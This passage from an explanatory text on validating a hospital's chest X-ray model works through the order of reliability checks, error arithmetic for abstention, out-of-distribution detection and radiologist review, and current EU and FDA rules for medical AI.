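A model that does well on one of these checks may do badly on another. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) evaluated more than 500 models on three real-world tasks. It measured accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on shifted data, resistance to deliberate manipulation, calibration and OOD detection. The five measures were largely independent, with a few exceptions that seemed specific to one dataset.

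A developer therefore can't infer good OOD detection from good calibration, and has to test both. The finding also means improving one property doesn't usually require sacrificing another. More training data, ensembles and fine-tuning of large pre-trained models improved the overall reliability score. The finding is compatible with Xia and Bouganis's results, because they compared different scores on the same model, while Corso and colleagues compared different models.

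The overall score is an average of the five measures, so a model with four perfect results and a zero for OOD detection would still get 0.8. The models are also from 2023 or earlier. And a hospital can't work out from the independence between measures how many scans two checks would both flag, which determines how much the second check adds.

### The order of work

Some checks depend on the results of others, so repairs to the model should come before calibration. If the hospital calibrated its model first and then retrained it to fix the problem with drains, the temperature of 1.45 would no longer be valid.

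| Step | Data needed | Repeat after a model update? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Slice search and repair | Labelled cases outside the training set, with fresh cases to confirm each slice and test the repair | Yes, including tests of slices found earlier |
| 2. Calibration | Labelled cases, from a few hundred for temperature scaling to thousands for flexible methods | Yes |
| 3. Abstention threshold | One labelled set for choosing the threshold and another for the error bound | Yes |
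| 4. OOD detector | Training data, held-back familiar inputs for the threshold, and likely unfamiliar inputs for testing | Yes, if it uses the model's features or scores |
| 5. Stream monitor | Several months of ordinary inputs and outputs, then a random sample of labels after release | Yes for tests on outputs, no for tests on raw inputs |
| 6. Final test of the whole system | Labelled cases that played no part in steps 1 to 5 | Yes, with new cases |

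If the hospital uses an additive rule, it has to build the detector before it can set the threshold, so steps 3 and 4 become one. All scans from the same patient should go into the same set. Otherwise the final test would include people whose earlier scans helped train or adjust the system.

If the hospital only raises its confidence threshold, it can keep the temperature and the detector. It still needs a new error bound, a new reference for the monitor's abstention rate and a new final test.

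The final test should measure the system as patients will encounter it, with every check switched on, and should include enough scans to estimate the error rate precisely. Suppose the complete system accepts 73% of scans and is wrong on 2.7% of those. In a test of 2,000 scans, it would accept about 1,460 and make 39 errors on them, giving a 95% confidence interval for the error rate of about 2.0% to 3.6%. The test would include only about 40 scans from children and 100 from patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, so the hospital should add more cases from both groups and report their results separately.

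If the final test leads the developers to change anything, those cases become development data, and the next test needs new ones.

### What the combination achieves at the hospital

The totals below cover one month's 10,200 scans. Every accepted prediction for a child counts as an error, because nobody has shown that the model works for children. The abstention rule withholds predictions for 2,000 adult scans and 120 children's scans. A feature-based detector then flags another 160 adult scans and 40 children's scans. Finally, the hospital sends the 400 remaining patients with a collapsed lung and no drain to a radiologist.

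| Checks in use | Silent errors | Reviews | Total errors if reviewers are wrong on 10% of referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200 | 0 | 1,200 |
| Abstention | 400 | 2,120 | 612 |
| Abstention and OOD detector | 360 | 2,320 | 592 |
| Abstention, detector and review of the no-drain slice | 200 | 2,720 | 472 |

With all the checks in use, silent errors fall by 83%, but total errors fall by only 61%, because radiologists make 272 mistakes of their own. The remaining 200 silent errors affect 160 adults outside the slice and 40 children.

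Allowing for reviewers' mistakes, abstention takes 3.6 reviews to prevent one error, reviewing the slice takes 3.3, and the detector takes 10. The detector catches 40 errors, but radiologists make about 20 new ones on the 200 scans it flags, most of them on adults whose scans the model had read correctly.

The detector's benefit also depends on assuming that the model is wrong on every accepted scan of a child. If the model were right on half of them, the detector would catch 20 errors and the radiologists would add 20, so the total number of errors would not change.

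A rule based on date of birth would do better. Adding it to abstention would send the other 80 children's scans to a radiologist, leaving 320 silent errors and 2,200 reviews, for a total of 540 errors. If the hospital also reviewed the no-drain slice, the total would fall to 420, compared with 472 with the detector. A detector is still worth considering for inputs that no rule anticipates, such as a wrist X-ray in the wrong queue, but these figures don't include such inputs.

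The table also assumes that the model was right on all 160 adult scans that the detector flagged, and that none of them came from the no-drain slice. This is slightly pessimistic, because if 4% of those predictions were wrong, as among the other accepted scans, the detector would catch about six more errors.

The second is much more important. The hospital has to recognise the no-drain slice without using the model's verdict or the diagnosis that partly defines the slice. Suppose it uses the request form and has to review 2,000 accepted scans to include the 400 that matter. Silent errors would fall to about 166, but the hospital would do 4,320 reviews and make 432 mistakes in them. The total would be 598 errors, slightly worse than not reviewing the slice. The hospital would need a more precise way to select these patients, or would have to repair the model.

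### Reviewers and other fallbacks

A review is useful only if someone has the time to do it properly. The full set of checks produces about 90 reviews a day, which would take 136 hours a month at three minutes each. If the extra work made radiologists hurry and raised their error rate on referrals from 10% to 15%, total errors would rise from 472 to 608, and the benefit of reviewing the slice would disappear.

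A department without enough time to review every referral should start with the group that has the highest error rate. The model is wrong on 40% of the scans from the no-drain slice, 34% of the adult scans withheld for low confidence and 20% of those the detector flagged. The department should also take urgency into account.

Demand for human review also rises when image quality falls. If a faulty X-ray machine pushed the abstention rate from 20% to 28%, the department would have 800 more reviews a month, with poorer images to read. It would need spare reviewing capacity, or a plan to stop using the model on images from that machine.

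Reviewers can also rely too much on the model, which is wrong on 1,000 of the 2,720 scans that the full system sends to them. If they saw its prediction and followed it on 30% of those 1,000 scans, this alone would cause 300 mistakes, more than the 272 in the table. If they always followed it, total errors would return to 1,200 and the reviews would achieve nothing. Radiologists can guard against this by recording their own reading before they see the model's. The department can also mix in scans with known diagnoses to measure how often reviewers repeat the model's mistakes.

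**Learning to defer** takes reviewers' mistakes into account. An ordinary abstention rule considers only whether the model is likely to be wrong. A deferral rule also estimates how likely the reviewer is to be wrong on the same case, and refers it when

(cost of an error) · (model's chance of error − reviewer's chance of error) > cost of a review.

If the hospital counts one error as equal to 20 reviews and radiologists are wrong on 10% of referrals, referring a scan is worthwhile only when the model's chance of error exceeds 15%, rather than the 5% under Chow's rule. A scan with 92% confidence would go to a radiologist under Chow's rule, but not under this one. To learn such a rule, the hospital needs radiologists' independent readings of many scans with confirmed diagnoses, including scans on which the model is confident. It has to update its estimates of radiologists' accuracy when the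 staff or their working conditions change.

Some systems leave no time for a person to decide. A car that loses track of the road needs a safe default, such as slowing down and pulling over. Even that can be dangerous on a railway crossing, so the default has to depend on the situation. Li and colleagues mention fire detection, where people would learn to ignore an alarm that steam often set off, even though sounding it seems the obvious default.

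For the hospital, "no collapsed lung" would be a bad default when no radiologist is available at night. It would be safer to mark the scan as unread, move it to the front of the queue and tell the treating doctor. The final test should include scans that get the default, because it affects patients as much as the model's predictions do.

### What official bodies ask for

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, a 2025 report from the US National Academies, calls for machine learning to become part of established safety engineering. Its research agenda includes better ways to detect and handle inputs outside the conditions a system was built for. The report is advice to researchers and funders, so a hospital can't use it as a standard for certifying its model.

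The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include much diagnostic software, to have risk management, suitable data, appropriate accuracy and robustness, human oversight and monitoring after release. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The people who oversee it must be able to understand its limits, override its output and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. The Act doesn't set a maximum ECE or require a particular OOD detector.

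The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties take effect in stages, and the high-risk rules don't yet apply to a model like the hospital's. The original text applied those rules to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2027. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moved that date to August 2, 2028 at the latest. For other high-risk uses, such as hiring, they moved the date from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 at the latest.

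The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software as a medical device. Its draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers test on data independent of the training data, report performance for relevant subgroups and describe how they will monitor the device in use.

In December 2024, the FDA finalised separate guidance on model updates. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and validate them, and the risks they might create. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. For the hospital's model, such a plan could cover retraining on more patients without a drain, along with the slice tests, calibration and final test that must follow.
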